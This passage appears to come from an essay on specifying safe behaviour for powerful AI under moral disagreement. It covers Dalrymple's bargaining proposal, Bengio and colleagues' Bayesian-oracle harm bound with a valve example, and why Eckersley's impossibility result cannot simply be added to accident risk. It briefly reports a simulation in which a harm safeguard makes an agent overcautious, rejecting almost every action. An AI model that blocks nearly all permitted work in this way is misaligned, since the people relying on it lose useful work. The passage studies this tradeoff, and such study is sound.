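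For the remaining differences, Dalrymple proposes to accept everyone's specifications and look for a Nash bargaining solution. If the bargaining failed, a randomly chosen person would decide. Another commenter objected that this gives fanatics enormous power. Suppose one person in a thousand would use a powerful machine to torture everyone else, which scores −1,000,000 for each victim. If the bargaining failed, this threat would lower everyone else's expected score by about 1,000, so they would accept very bad terms to reach an agreement. Dalrymple could forbid torture in the shared specification before the bargaining starts, but the bargaining wouldn't settle what else belongs in that specification, which would then be the most important decision.

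### Trusting the most worrying plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a method that seems suited to disagreement. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If every member is equally credible, the committee can safely use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, because the true probability can't be higher. If some are less credible, the committee can ignore those whose theories fit the evidence badly.

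In the version that makes the weakest assumptions about the data, the machine ranks its hypotheses by their current probability. It keeps a hypothesis i if

P(i) ≥ α × (P(i) + the total probability of all likelier hypotheses)

and then uses the highest probability of harm among those it has kept. This figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true hypothesis had at the start.

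The engineers' two hypotheses about the valve started with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and implied yearly release frequencies of 2 and 50 in a million. Whichever hypothesis is true, it started with a probability of at least 0.3, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. With α at 0.01, the machine keeps both hypotheses, and the bound is 50 in a million instead of the probability-weighted average of 16.4 in a million.

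The safeguard can make an agent too cautious. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among ten actions with unknown rewards, where any reward above a certain level caused a fatal explosion. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses.

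Evidence gradually reduces this caution when the doubt is about facts. If the valve is independent of the pipe, enough tests will make the other hypothesis so improbable that the machine drops it, and the bound falls to 2 in a million. But Welfare and Rights predict the same leaks and the same deaths, and differ only over which deaths count, so the odds between them stay at 0.6 to 0.4 however much data the machine collects.

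Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case. One hypothesis defines harm as what actually happens, and another defines it as what the instruments record. As long as the instruments work, both predict the same observations, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The simpler form of their bound relies on the true theory eventually becoming more probable than the others. It assumes that no two theories predict the same observations, so it doesn't apply to these cases. The version with α does apply if one of the listed value systems is correct. But the machine never drops Welfare or Rights, so it always has to respect both. This is the same as the first approach and has the same risk of leaving no permitted action.

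The method carries over better to doubt about what a specification means. If the regulator wrote "fatal release", the machine may be unsure whether she meant to include someone who dies in hospital a month later. There is a fact about what she meant, and her answers are evidence of it. The machine could also learn from examples that villagers have labelled as harmful. These labels would show how the villagers use the word, but they are evidence of what is really harmful only if we assume that the villagers are good judges.

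### Why the two kinds of doubt do not add up

Eckersley's theorem implies that at least one of the four conditions on populations has a probability of 1/4 or more of failing. The definitions in Eckersley and in Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that adding this number to a machine's accident probability would not account for the missing uncertainty. If a machine relies on the four conditions and has an accident probability of at most 10 in a million, the sum of 0.25001 would not be its total failure probability. This is an inference, since neither source discusses such a sum.

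The 1/4 measures how strongly somebody believes that one population is better than another, contrary to one of the conditions, while the 10 in a million measures how strongly somebody believes that an accident will happen. A machine locked in a box, with no effect on anything, has an accident probability of zero. Its designers would still be just as unsure about the four conditions, so the sum would give it a failure probability of 0.25. Adding the same 1/4 to every possible action could not help anyone choose between them, and no action would meet a limit of 10 in a million.

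If both numbers are degrees of belief, a person can meaningfully ask how likely it is that either an accident happens or a condition is false. Adding the numbers doesn't answer that question, because the 1/4 is a minimum and the 10 in a million is a maximum. Their sum is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the combined probability.

A calculation of harm can account for doubt about values by weighting each specification's probability of harm by the credence in that specification and adding up the results. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 50 in a million for the large store, 110 for the small one and 540 for none. Every term includes the probability of an event, and the figures change with the action. Eckersley's 1/4 can't replace either factor, because it is neither a credence in a particular specification nor the probability of an event.
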